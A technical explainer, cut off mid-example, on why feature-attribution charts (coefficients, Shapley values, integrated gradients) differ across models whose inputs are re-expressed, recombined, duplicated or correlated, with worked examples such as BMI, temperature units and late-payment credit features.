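# Comparing feature attributions across models that use different, correlated or equivalent input features

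## Feature attributions and what differs when two models use different inputs

Feature attribution divides a predictive model's output among its features, or input variables. The result is usually a bar chart that ranks the features. Analysts use these charts to check a model, to justify a decision to the person it affects, or to look for clues about a disease or a material. The charts are hard to compare when two models predict the same outcome from different features, because some features appear in only one chart and shared features may have bars of different lengths.

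In *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on hospital records to predict whether a patient would die, start dialysis or receive a transplant. The top feature in three of the models (a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine) was eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. When they removed eGFR and retrained the models, serum creatinine, the blood level of a waste product, became the top feature in all three, and the ranks of the other features changed little.

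The patients were the same both times, so nothing about their kidneys had changed. Clinicians normally calculate eGFR from serum creatinine, age and sex, which explains why one can stand in for the other. Qian and colleagues took the result as a sign that their rankings were stable. Yet someone who saw only the first chart would name eGFR as the leading predictor, and someone who saw only the second would name creatinine. These two readers may disagree about the world, about the models, or only about a way of scoring, depending on what the bars measure.

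### Coefficients, contributions and global importance

People use the word "importance" for at least three quantities. A small linear model keeps them apart. Suppose a utility forecasts a town's electricity demand in megawatts from the temperature T in degrees Celsius and the relative humidity H in per cent:

demand = 50 + 2T + 0.5H

A coefficient is the change in the output per unit of one feature, with the other features held fixed. Here the coefficients are 2 megawatts per degree and 0.5 megawatts per percentage point. Because they depend on the features' units, ranking them means comparing degrees with percentage points. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, gives the example of height, whose coefficient becomes much larger when the analyst switches from centimetres to metres.

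A feature's contribution is the part of one prediction that a method credits to that feature, relative to some baseline and in units of the model's output. For a linear model with the average input as the baseline, it is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, gives this formula for linear models with independent features. If the mean temperature is 20 degrees and the mean humidity is 60 per cent, then on a day with 22 degrees and 80 per cent humidity, temperature contributes 2 × 2 = 4 megawatts and humidity contributes 0.5 × 20 = 10. These add up to 14, the gap between that day's forecast of 134 and the average forecast of 120.

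Global importance is a feature's score over a whole dataset. One common version is the mean absolute contribution. If temperature differs from its mean by 8 degrees on a typical day of the year, and humidity by 10 points, the scores are 16 megawatts for temperature and 5 for humidity. Temperature therefore matters more over the year, even though humidity mattered more in the same model on the day in question. Another version, permutation importance, is the rise in prediction error after the analyst shuffles a feature's values among the cases. Lee and Miyamoto (2026), in *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features*, computed both versions for a model of the band gap, a property that governs how well a material conducts electricity. Shuffling the top feature, a calculation of the same band gap that takes less computation, raised the error by 2.91 electronvolts. Shuffling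 each of the next three features raised it by between 0.28 and 0.35 electronvolts.

Statisticians knew about the problem long before machine learning researchers did. Grömping recounts a distinction by the political scientist Christopher Achen between theoretical importance (the raw coefficient, where a natural scale exists), level importance (the coefficient times the feature's mean) and dispersion importance (the coefficient rescaled by the spread of the feature and of the outcome). In the demand model, level importance is 40 megawatts for temperature and 30 for humidity, a third pair of numbers that differs from the other two. Grömping concludes that no measure in this family has a convincing theoretical basis, though some are adequate for a crude assessment.

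### Shapley values and the treatment of absent features

In a nonlinear model the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, and there is no single coefficient to multiply. The most popular way out is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Features take the place of players. A value function v gives a number to every subset S of the features, and the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

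φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the amount that a feature adds on arrival, averaged over all orders in which the features could arrive.

With two players there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

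φ₁ = ½ (v({1}) − v(∅)) + ½ (v({1, 2}) − v({2})).

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, apply Shapley values to a language model that sorts company descriptions into industries. The players are the words "AI" and "lending" in a one-line description of a lender. The model gives the technology sector a probability of 0.24 with neither word in the sentence, 0.82 with "AI" alone, 0.05 with "lending" alone, and 0.56 with both. Adding "AI" raises the probability by 0.58 when "lending" is absent and by 0.51 when it is present, so the Shapley value of "AI" is the average, 0.545. Adding "lending" changes the probability by −0.19 without "AI" and by −0.26 with it, so its Shapley value is −0.225. The two values sum to 0.32, the difference between the probabilities with both words and with neither.

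Most models need a number in every field, so an analyst cannot delete a patient's blood pressure the way one deletes a word from a sentence. The analyst must instead decide what v(S) means when some features are absent, and usually chooses one of two definitions.

Marginal Shapley values, which some papers call interventional, fill in absent features from background data, ignoring the values of the features that are present. The value function v(S) is the average of f(x_S, X′), where f is the model, x_S holds the known values and X′ supplies the rest from randomly drawn background cases. For a tall man of unknown weight, the method averages the model's output over the weights of everyone in the background data, including any children. A simpler variant uses one fixed reference input instead of many background cases.

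Conditional Shapley values, also called observational Shapley values, fill in the absent features from their distribution given the present ones, so v(S) is the expected value of f(X) given that X_S = x_S. For example, if a man's height is present and his weight is absent, the model's output is averaged over the weights of men of his height.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same when the features are independent, but can differ considerably when they are correlated. Suppose the model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. Both features have mean 0 and equal 1 in the case being explained, and the expected value of x₁ given x₂ is 0.8x₂. Marginal values give x₁ a contribution of 1 and x₂ a contribution of 0. Under conditional values, learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, while learning it after x₁ changes nothing. x₂ therefore receives ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4, and x₁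 receives the remaining 0.6. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) reports the same effect on real data, in a linear model of diabetes progression where conditional values gave credit to seven features that the model did not use.

Researchers have disputed for years whether marginal or conditional values are right. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) rejects conditional values for correlated features because, it argues, they turn mere correlation into "non-existent causal effects". That objection is strong if a contribution is meant to show what would happen to the output if somebody changed the input, but much weaker if it is only meant to show what information a feature carries. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, criticize both kinds of value.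 Marginal values require the model's output for combinations that never occur, such as a third feature that should equal the product of the first two but doesn't, and the model has learned nothing about such cases. Conditional values require an additional model of how all the features depend on one another.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose, and they give an experiment in support of each. In a loan-default model, setting an applicant's highest-ranked features to their average lowered the predicted risk faster when the features were ranked by marginal values. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal contribution is exactly the change produced by replacing it with its average. The other experiment used real gene-expression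 data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 from a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a single gene from a correlated group. However, marginal values gave a similar improvement when the model was fitted with a different method that spreads weight over correlated genes. Some of an apparent effect of the scoring method can therefore come from the model.

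A chart's label often doesn't make clear whether the values are marginal or conditional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations, then assumed independent features to make them computable, which yields marginal values in practice. Kumar and colleagues class the general-purpose Kernel SHAP algorithm as marginal and one version of its counterpart for decision trees as conditional.

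### Three relations between feature sets

How much agreement one may expect between two charts depends on how the two feature sets relate to each other.

A re-expression is a reversible change in how information is written. For example, one model may take temperature in Celsius, while another takes it in Fahrenheit, converts it to Celsius and applies the same function. The two models make identical predictions, so it is reasonable to want identical contributions too. Sundararajan and Najmi formalize this as affine scale invariance, which requires that a feature's attribution not depend on its unit or zero point. The coefficient must still change, because a Fahrenheit degree is smaller. Whether a re-expression is reversible depends on the whole set of features. Height and weight can be recovered from body mass index (BMI) and height together, but not from BMI alone.

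Duplication means that a model receives the same information twice. Two features are duplicates if each fully determines the other, as when a model takes temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. There is no factual basis in the weather for splitting the credit between the two columns. At best, their joint credit would equal what a single column would have received, but Kumar and colleagues show that conditional Shapley values can violate even this condition.

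In practice, features are usually partly correlated, so each carries some of the other's information and some of its own. Lan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Associations of body roundness index and body mass index*, modelled the worsening of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. They trained random forests with BMI, with the body roundness index (calculated from height and waist circumference), or with both. Each index ranked high when the other was left out. When both were included, BMI contributed less and body roundness stayed ahead of it. The models' predictions also differed. In one of the two patient groups, the model with body roundness reached an AUC of 0.73 and the model with BMI reached 0.68 (AUC measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases, and 0.5 is chance). No quantity has to stay the same between such models. The measures of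 body size may matter about as much as a group in each model, but that is an empirical guess, and it can fail if one index is the better measurement.

Creatinine and eGFR in the kidney study are another example. The models' nine features did not include age or sex, so neither measure fully determined the other.

### What can change between two charts

Even when it is clear how two models' feature sets are related, their attribution charts can differ because the fitted functions, the features scored, or the baselines differ.

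When Qian and colleagues dropped eGFR and retrained, each fitting procedure produced a new function of the remaining features, in which creatinine presumably replaced much of eGFR's contribution. The two charts can both be accurate because they describe different functions.

Adding a feature to the list being scored can change conditional attributions even when the model stays the same. Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, with age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as features. They computed conditional values for these four features, then recomputed them with BMI on the list, without changing the model's coefficients or giving it access to BMI. BMI received credit and the importance of the other features fell. Marginal values would have been zero for BMI and unchanged for the other features.

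In the demand model, temperature contributes +4 megawatts on a 22-degree day when the baseline is the yearly average of 20 degrees, but −8 megawatts when it is the July average of 26. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several baselines in common use, including an input of all zeros, the population mean and random training cases, and argue that a published attribution should always state which one it used. Lee and Miyamoto used each model's own training data as its baseline. With this choice, two models trained on different samples will have different baselines unless they are deliberately given the same one.

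When the inputs and the baseline are held fixed, some comparisons of attributions across models are guaranteed to hold. Chen and Guo prove one such guarantee for Shapley values with a single reference input. If moving a feature from its reference value to its actual value raises the output of model f at least as much as that of model g, whatever values the other features take, then the feature's Shapley value in f is at least as large as in g. They then try to extend this to different features in different models, such as gross margin in one company's model and earnings in another's, but the extension fails. One feature may add more than the other when each is added first and less when each is added last, so either can have the larger Shapley value. One value can still be subtracted from the other, as both may be in the same output units, but a larger value for gross margin need not reflect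 a larger effect in any single situation.

Two further sources of disagreement do not depend on the choice of features. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term Rashomon effect for the fact that many different models can describe the same data equally well. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class whose error is within a chosen limit, usually the error of the best model plus a small allowance. According to the overview in *VAR* (2025), a paper on a visual tool for exploring such sets, they are unavoidable when data are finite, and noise in the data makes them large. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes one response, which is to report a feature's importance as a range over the whole set instead of one figure from one model.

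*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) examines how far feature attributions can diverge when two models use the same inputs. Over 24 datasets, the study compared pairs of models that made the same yes-or-no decisions from the same features. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two sets of SHAP values was below 0.5. This is less surprising than it sounds, because two models can agree on every decision while their underlying scores differ. The disagreement was worst between models of different types, such as tree ensembles and linear models. When the features and the type of model change at once, the difference in attributions may therefore not be due to the features alone.

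Retraining noise is the change in attributions when the same model is trained again with another random seed. It is the baseline for judging other changes in attributions. If an attribution changes by a tenth after a feature is swapped, and by as much when only the seed changes, the first change is not evidence that the swap had an effect.

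## Changed units and recombined features: which attributions convert exactly

Two models' features differ least when only the units change. Suppose a model's output rises by 1.8 for every degree Celsius. If an analyst rewrites the model to take Fahrenheit, its output rises by 1 for every degree Fahrenheit and its predictions stay the same.

The two coefficients, 1.8 and 1, differ, but anyone who knows the conversion factor can turn one into the other. Attributions from gradient times input, a method common for neural networks, are harder to convert. The method multiplies the slope of the output by the feature's current value. On a day of 25°C, which is 77°F, it gives 1.8 × 25 = 45 for the Celsius model and 1 × 77 = 77 for the Fahrenheit model. They differ by 32 because the method in effect measures temperature from zero, and 0°C and 0°F are different temperatures. Since F = 1.8C + 32, rewriting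 the Celsius model in Fahrenheit moves a constant of 32 out of the intercept and into the temperature term.

The gap disappears if both models measure temperature's contribution relative to the same day. Relative to a day of 15°C (59°F), the contribution is 1.8 × 10 = 18 in the Celsius model and 1 × 18 = 18 in the Fahrenheit model. The table also includes integrated gradients, which add up the slope of the output along a straight path from a baseline to the input, and variance-based importance, which is a global score. Owen and Prieur (2016) show in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that, for a linear model with independent features, this score equals the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. The last row assumes a standard deviation of 5°C, or 9°F.

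| Quantity | Celsius model | Fahrenheit model |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1.8 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 45 | 77 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 in the model's own unit | 45 | 77 |
| Integrated gradients from 15°C (59°F) | 18 | 18 |
| Shapley value relative to 15°C (59°F) | 18 | 18 |
| Variance-based importance | 81 | 81 |

### Affine scale invariance

The equation behind Sundararajan and Najmi's affine scale invariance makes clear what has to change along with the unit. An affine change replaces a feature xᵢ with c·xᵢ + d, where c is not zero. Call this change T, the input x, the baseline x′ and the model f. An attribution method A has affine scale invariance if

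A(x, x′, f) = A(T(x), T(x′), f ∘ T⁻¹).

The expression f ∘ T⁻¹ stands for a model that converts the new units back to the old ones and then applies f. The input, the baseline and the model must therefore all change together. Gradient times input breaks the rule because its baseline is zero in every unit. Integrated gradients satisfy the rule only if the analyst converts the baseline too, which is why the two rows in the table differ.

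According to Sundararajan and Najmi, integrated gradients, conditional Shapley values and Shapley values with a single reference input all have the property. Marginal Shapley values also have it, because they average single-reference values over many background cases.

A better-known requirement, implementation invariance, requires equal attributions for two models that compute the same function. It does not cover unit changes, because the Celsius and Fahrenheit models compute different functions. An input of 25 means a warm day in one and a freezing day in the other. Sarpong and Commey's list of 17 axioms for attribution methods includes implementation invariance but not affine scale invariance. A method's formal guarantees may therefore not cover unit changes.

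Two methods can both be affine scale invariant and still give different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi take the function (x₁ + x₂)³ and move from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (5, 1), which raises the output by 216. Integrated gradients give 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. A change of units leaves both pairs the same, so the difference between them remains, and a conversion is exact only between two charts made with the same method.

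### Other reversible changes to a single feature

Analysts often take the logarithm of a skewed feature such as income. This transformation is reversible but not affine, yet it does not change Shapley values because of how the value function v(S) is defined.

Suppose a new model takes u = h(x₁) in place of x₁, converts u back to x₁ and then runs the old model. This requires h to be reversible. Marginal Shapley values are computed from the model's outputs on mixtures of the input and background cases. If the analyst also applies h to the background cases, every mixture in the new version corresponds to one in the old version, and both models give the same output for it. For conditional Shapley values, knowing u is equivalent to knowing x₁, just as knowing a person's log income is equivalent to knowing their income, so the expected output is the same too. Shapley values depend only on the v(S),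 which are all equal, so the two models have the same Shapley values.

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove the result for conditional values. Their proof allows a "feature" to be a vector, which will matter for groups. Owen and Prieur had already proved a global version, in which v(S) is the share of the output's variance that the features in S explain. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) states the same property for SAGE, a global score based on a model's predictive power.

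The condition about the background data is easy to violate by accident. Suppose a model's output is 3·ln(weight), the person whose prediction is being explained weighs 90 kg, and the background consists of two people who weigh 60 and 100 kg. Averaging over the two people gives a contribution of 0.45, whether the data list weights or log weights. Many analysts would instead use the average person as a single baseline. That baseline is 80 kg if the data list weights, which gives 3·ln(90/80) = 0.35, but about 77.5 kg if they list log weights, which gives 0.45. Using the mean as the baseline is safe for affine changes, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the mean converts in the same way as the individual values.

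Another practical weakness of conditional values is that the analyst must estimate the expected output from limited data. Sundararajan and Najmi do so by averaging over cases whose values lie within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the input's. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which cases fall within that range, but taking logarithms can, so the estimates may shift even though the exact values would not.

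Integrated gradients do not share the general guarantee. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The path between the two is a straight line. An affine change stretches or shifts the line but leaves it straight, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain. A logarithm or a square bends it.

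For f = x₁²·x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients uses the straight path along which both features equal t. The slope with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which integrates to 2/3, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁² = t², which integrates to 1/3. If the model takes u = x₁² instead of x₁, a reversible change as long as x₁ is not negative, the function becomes u·x₂ and the attributions become 1/2 each. Shapley values are 1/2 each in both versions.

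This matters to a dispute over whether integrated gradients or Shapley values are fairer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn discuss a product in which one feature is raised to the power of 100 and the other to the power of 1. Integrated gradients give the first feature 100/101 of the credit. They find this equitable and call the equal split of Shapley values naive. But if the dataset stored the hundredth power as the feature, integrated gradients would also split the credit equally. The 100/101 share depends on how somebody chose to record the feature, which is awkward when comparing models with different features.

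Taking a feature's logarithm can change its integrated gradients attribution only if the feature interacts with others in the model. If x₁ enters only through a separate term, as in g(x₁) + k(x₂), its attribution is the full change in g, whatever path is used.

### Constant shifts in neural networks

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) gave the early demonstration of the baseline problem, using image classifiers. It studied methods that produce a heatmap of the pixels that matter to a prediction. It proposed a requirement called input invariance, which says that a transformation of the input that does not affect the model should not affect the heatmap either.

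In one experiment, a network was trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A second network took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. It had the same weights, and only the constants in its first layer changed, from b to b − w·m, where w stands for the weights and m for the shift (−1 for every pixel). This change cancels the shift exactly, so the two networks made identical predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3 per cent.

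Raw gradients gave the same heatmap for both networks, but gradient times input gave different ones. Integrated gradients also gave different heatmaps when the baseline was an image of zeros, which is black in the first encoding and white in the second. They gave the same heatmap when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in the data, because that value moves with the shift. Whether the heatmaps from deep Taylor decomposition matched also depended on its reference point. SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the image, changed none of these outcomes.

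Kindermans and colleagues also showed that the black baseline is not safe in general. They added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again changed the network to compensate. A uniformly black baseline cannot follow a shift that differs from pixel to pixel, so the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. Finally, they calculated the shift that would make gradient times input produce a drawing of a cat, and limited the shift's size so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the explanations from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with either baseline. PatternAttribution, the only attribution method that passed every test, derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift does not change.

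These experiments are consistent with the claim that integrated gradients have affine scale invariance, because the experimenters shifted the images without applying the same shift to the baseline. If they had also added the checkerboard or the cat to the baseline, it would have cancelled out of x − x′. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) makes the same point about a uniform shift, noting that the integrals are equal when the start and end of the path move by the same amount.

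The test also covers only the addition of a constant, while a change of units can rescale a feature too. Raw gradients pass the test because adding a constant leaves a slope unchanged, but they change with rescaling. For example, a slope of 1 per degree Fahrenheit becomes 1.8 per degree Celsius.

Many analysts standardize tabular features before training by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A baseline of zero then represents a patient with average values, whereas in a model with raw inputs it represents a patient whose blood pressure and weight are both zero. Two charts labeled "baseline: zero" may therefore show comparisons with different reference patients.

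### When the analyst refits the model

So far, the second model has been the first model with a unit converter applied to its inputs. In practice, an analyst who receives data in Fahrenheit will usually train a new model, which may not be a converted copy of the old one. Amoukou and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to converted copies.

Whether the fit converts depends on the fitting procedure. Ordinary least squares gives the same line in either unit. A decision tree splits the data at thresholds, so it depends mainly on the order of the values. Converting to Fahrenheit or taking a logarithm preserves that order. Ridge regression depends on units because it adds a penalty proportional to the square of each coefficient. The penalty on the Celsius coefficient of 1.8 is 3.24 times the penalty on the equivalent Fahrenheit coefficient of 1.

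Changing units can substantially change a ridge model's attributions. With one feature measured from its mean, the ridge coefficient is Σxy / (Σx² + λ), where y is the outcome and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the unpenalized slope is 1.8 per degree Celsius and λ equals Σx² in Celsius, the penalty halves the coefficient to 0.9. In Fahrenheit, Σx² is 3.24 times as large but λ is the same, so the coefficient falls only from 1 to 0.76. A day 10°C above the baseline contributes 9 in the Celsius model and 13.8 in the Fahrenheit model, and the models' predictions differ too. The lasso has the same problem because it penalizes the coefficient's absolute size, which before the penalty is 1.8 in Celsius and 1 in Fahrenheit. Standardizing the feature before fitting solves this for changes of unit, because both units give the same standardized column, but not for logarithms.

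In a blog post for practitioners, the Netherlands eScience Center warns that different preprocessing generally leads to a different model with different SHAP values, with an exception for unit conversion in some variants of SHAP. The warning is sound for refitted models. If a model is rewritten rather than refitted, the exception extends to every reversible change to a single feature.

Some methods explain a model by fitting a second one to it, and their attributions can fail to convert even when the model in the new units is an exact copy of the original. LIME perturbs an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to nearby samples. Sarpong and Commey note that the result holds only relative to the perturbations that define the local neighbourhood. Suppose a model's output is flat up to 28°C and rises above it. On a 25°C day, samples within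 5 degrees Celsius reach 30°C and include part of the rise. Samples within 5 degrees Fahrenheit reach only 27.8°C, so temperature appears to have no effect. Defining the neighbourhood in standard deviations would fix this example. A penalty in the linear fit would bring back the ridge problem.

### The transpose rule for several features

Two feature sets can also hold the same information in different combinations of columns. For linear models, an exact rule converts the coefficients from one set to the other. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) derive it in *Transferable XAI* for features measured from their means, so that both models have the same constant c, the average prediction.

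Let x be the list of old features and w_old their coefficients, and let z be the list of new features with coefficients w_new. Suppose that a table of numbers M turns the new features into the old ones, x = Mz. The two models must make the same prediction:

w_newᵀz + c = w_oldᵀx + c

The constants cancel. Replacing x with Mz gives

w_newᵀz = w_oldᵀMz.

If this holds for every possible z, the multipliers of z must be equal, so w_newᵀ = w_oldᵀM. Writing both sides as columns gives the rule:

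w_new = Mᵀw_old

M converts new feature values into old ones, and its transpose Mᵀ converts coefficients in the opposite direction, from old to new. For example, when a temperature feature changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit, with both measured from the mean, the Celsius value is the Fahrenheit value divided by 1.8. M is therefore 1/1.8, and a coefficient of 1.8 on Celsius becomes 1 on Fahrenheit.

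With more than one feature, the rule has a consequence that is easy to miss. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, describe a credit model that counts a client's late payments. One version has x₁, the number of payments less than three months late, and x₂, the number more than three months late. They enter the score as x₁ + 2x₂. Another version records the total number of late payments, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, together with z₂, which is the same column as x₂. Since x₁ = z₁ − z₂ and x₂ = z₂,

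M = [1 −1; 0 1], and Mᵀ(1, 2) = (1, 1).

The coefficient of long delays has fallen from 2 to 1 because a different feature is now held fixed. Neither the column nor the predictions have changed. In the first version, one more long delay is an additional late payment. In the second, the total is fixed, so one more long delay means that a short delay has become a long one.

Contributions shift in the same way. For a client with one short and two long delays, relative to a client with none, the first version assigns 1 to short delays and 4 to long ones, while the second assigns 3 to the total and 2 to long delays. Both sum to 5. The sums always match for linear models, because w_newᵀz and w_oldᵀx are the same number. One can therefore compare the combined contribution of "late payments" across the two models, but comparing the bars labelled "long delays" would mislead.

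### Body mass index, height and weight

BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The formula is not linear, but its logarithm is:

ln(BMI) = ln(weight) − 2·ln(height)

Suppose a risk score is 3·ln(BMI). The row M = [1 −2] converts log weight and log height into log BMI. The transpose rule therefore gives coefficients of 3 and −6, so the score is 3·ln(weight) − 6·ln(height).

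A person of 90 kg and 1.70 m has a BMI of 31.1, and a baseline person of 75 kg and 1.75 m has a BMI of 24.5. In the BMI model, BMI contributes 3·ln(31.1/24.5), or about 0.72. In the model that uses weight and height, weight contributes 3·ln(90/75), or about 0.55, and height contributes −6·ln(1.70/1.75), or about 0.17, which also sum to 0.72.

A person of 95.4 kg and 1.75 m has the same BMI of 31.1 and the same contribution of 0.72, but all of it would come from weight. Splitting one BMI bar into weight and height bars therefore requires the person's height and weight, and combining the two bars into one requires the coefficients of log weight and log height to be in the ratio 1 to −2.

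A model with both BMI and height has no such restriction. Because ln(weight) = ln(BMI) + 2·ln(height), the coefficients (3, −6) for log weight and log height become (3, 0) for log BMI and log height. Height contributes 0.17 in the weight model and nothing in the BMI model, even though the two make identical predictions. If the original coefficients had been (3, −4), the new ones would be (3, 2), so being taller would lower the score in the first model and raise it in the second. These signs are consistent because the first height coefficient applies at a fixed weight, where a taller person is leaner, and the second applies at a fixed BMI, where a taller person is heavier.

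### Approximate and one-way conversions

Wang and colleagues suggest treating BMI, without logarithms, as roughly a multiple of weight minus a multiple of height. They learn such mappings from data to show them to users. The approximation works fairly well near the baseline person, where the slopes of BMI are 0.327 per kilogram and −28.0 per metre. For the person of 90 kg and 1.70 m, it gives a difference from the baseline of 6.3, and the true difference is 6.7. For someone of 120 kg and 1.60 m, however, it gives 18.9 instead of 22.4.

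An approximate conversion has the general form x = Mz + e, where e is the part of the old features that the new ones miss. The prediction is then (Mᵀw_old)ᵀz + w_oldᵀe. The last term belongs to none of the new features, and it can be large even when e is small if the missed part belongs to an old feature with a large coefficient. If an analyst refits the model on the new features and e is correlated with some of them, their coefficients will absorb part of this term and differ from Mᵀw_old, the values given by the transpose rule.

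A conversion can also be exact in one direction and impossible in the other. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, replaces the original columns with weighted sums of them and often keeps only the first few. Because these sums are exact, the transpose rule converts a linear model's coefficients for the components into coefficients for the original features, even if the analyst has dropped most of the components. The Netherlands eScience Center's claim that the original features are gone after PCA is therefore too pessimistic for linear models. In the other direction, a model that depends on a discarded component has no equivalent among models that take only the remaining ones. Binning a feature or merging categories loses information in a similar way.

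### Interactions across groups

With integrated gradients or marginal Shapley values, the contributions within a group can be added up if the model is linear, or if it is nonlinear but gives the group its own separate term, as in the BMI example. With conditional Shapley values, Amoukou and colleagues show that the sum generally differs from the value of the group as a whole.

Sums of marginal Shapley values also stop converting when features in different groups interact. Chen and colleagues show this by putting the late-payment features inside a logistic function, σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃), where x₃ is income and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The client has no short delays, 40 long ones and an income of 20, and the baseline is zero for all three. The output is practically 0 at the baseline, and either the long delays or the income alone raises it to practically 1.

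With the original columns, x₁ is zero and has no effect. Long delays and income each come first in half of the orders, and whichever comes first gets all the credit, so late payments as a group receive 1/2. After the analyst switches to the total and the number of long delays, both columns equal 40, and each can push the output to 1 by itself. (The paper prints 20 for both, which gives the same result.) Each of the three columns now comes first in a third of the orders, and two of them belong to late payments, so the group receives 2/3. The group gains credit only because it now has two columns that affect the output instead of one.

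Integrated gradients avoid this failure because they divide the change in output in proportion to each feature's part of the sum inside σ. Late payments account for 80 of the 100 points in both versions, so their share is 0.8 each time. Chen and colleagues prove that a group's summed integrated gradients stay the same under affine recombinations within the group, even when groups interact. This holds because the path stays straight and the group moves along it as a unit.

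Ratios are not affine, and replacing a feature with one changes both sums. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company's retained earnings and total assets, replacing earnings with the ratio of earnings to assets. The two features' combined share falls from 0.66 to 0.50 for Shapley values and from 0.58 to 0.49 for integrated gradients. The example is flawed because all features are zero at the baseline, where the ratio is 0/0, so some of the change may not come from the attribution methods.

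A medical example without this flaw leads to the same conclusion. The total dose of a drug is the patient's weight times the rate in milligrams per kilogram. The person weighs 90 kg, is 1.70 m tall and has a rate of 1, while the baseline person weighs 75 kg, is 1.75 m tall and has a rate of 0. With weight and height as features, weight contributes 7.5 mg and height nothing. With BMI and height as features, their Shapley values are about 9.8 and −2.5 mg, which sum to 7.3 mg. With integrated gradients, the sum also changes from 7.5 to 7.3 mg. The difference is small in this example, but it is not due to rounding.

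As a remedy, Chen and colleagues recommend the group Shapley value, which treats the whole group as a single player and switches all of its columns from the baseline to the input together. The value doesn't change under any reversible change within the group, for the same reason that an ordinary Shapley value doesn't change under a reversible change to one feature.

| Attribution of the group | Late payments: short and long | Late payments: total and long | Dose: weight and height | Dose: BMI and height |
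|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, summed | 0.50 | 0.67 | 7.5 mg | 7.3 mg |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 7.5 mg | 7.3 mg |
| Group Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.5 mg | 7.5 mg |

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on a public credit dataset with ten features. They took a client with several late payments and made the record worse by changing one payment from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days late. The summed attribution of late payments fell with Shapley values and integrated gradients, but not with a group method.

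The groups must be chosen before the comparison, and they must contain every column that the recombination involves. If one model uses the ratio of debt to income, debt and income belong in the same group. Chen and colleagues advise grouping features that describe the same characteristic in the same unit, such as counts of late payments, but see no need to group those counts with income.

Grouping gives only one number for the whole group. The Owen value divides that number among the members by a second round of Shapley values inside the group, but the division again depends on the choice of columns. In the late-payment example, the group's 0.5 goes entirely to long delays in the first version. In the second version, long delays receive 0.25 and the total receives the other 0.25.

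## Features that duplicate each other's information

The transpose rule needs a table M that turns the new features into the old ones. If the new model receives the same information twice, many such tables exist. Suppose an old model takes height in centimetres, with a coefficient of 1, and a new model takes height in both centimetres and inches. The new coefficients could be (1, 0), (0, 2.54), (0.5, 1.27) or any other weighted average of the first two pairs. All of these give the same predictions for every real person, because a person's height in centimetres is always 2.54 times their height in inches. The conversion therefore doesn't determine how much credit each feature should get.

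### Counting a duplicate as a third player

Kumar and colleagues show that conditional Shapley values depend on whether the analyst counts the duplicate as a feature at all. Take a model of health risk and a patient whose score is 8 points above average. A is the patient's age and B is their weight in kilograms. For illustration, suppose that knowing A alone raises the expected score by 4 points, knowing B alone raises it by 6, and knowing both raises it by 8:

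v(A) = 4, v(B) = 6, v(AB) = 8

Age adds 4 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Weight adds 6 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5.

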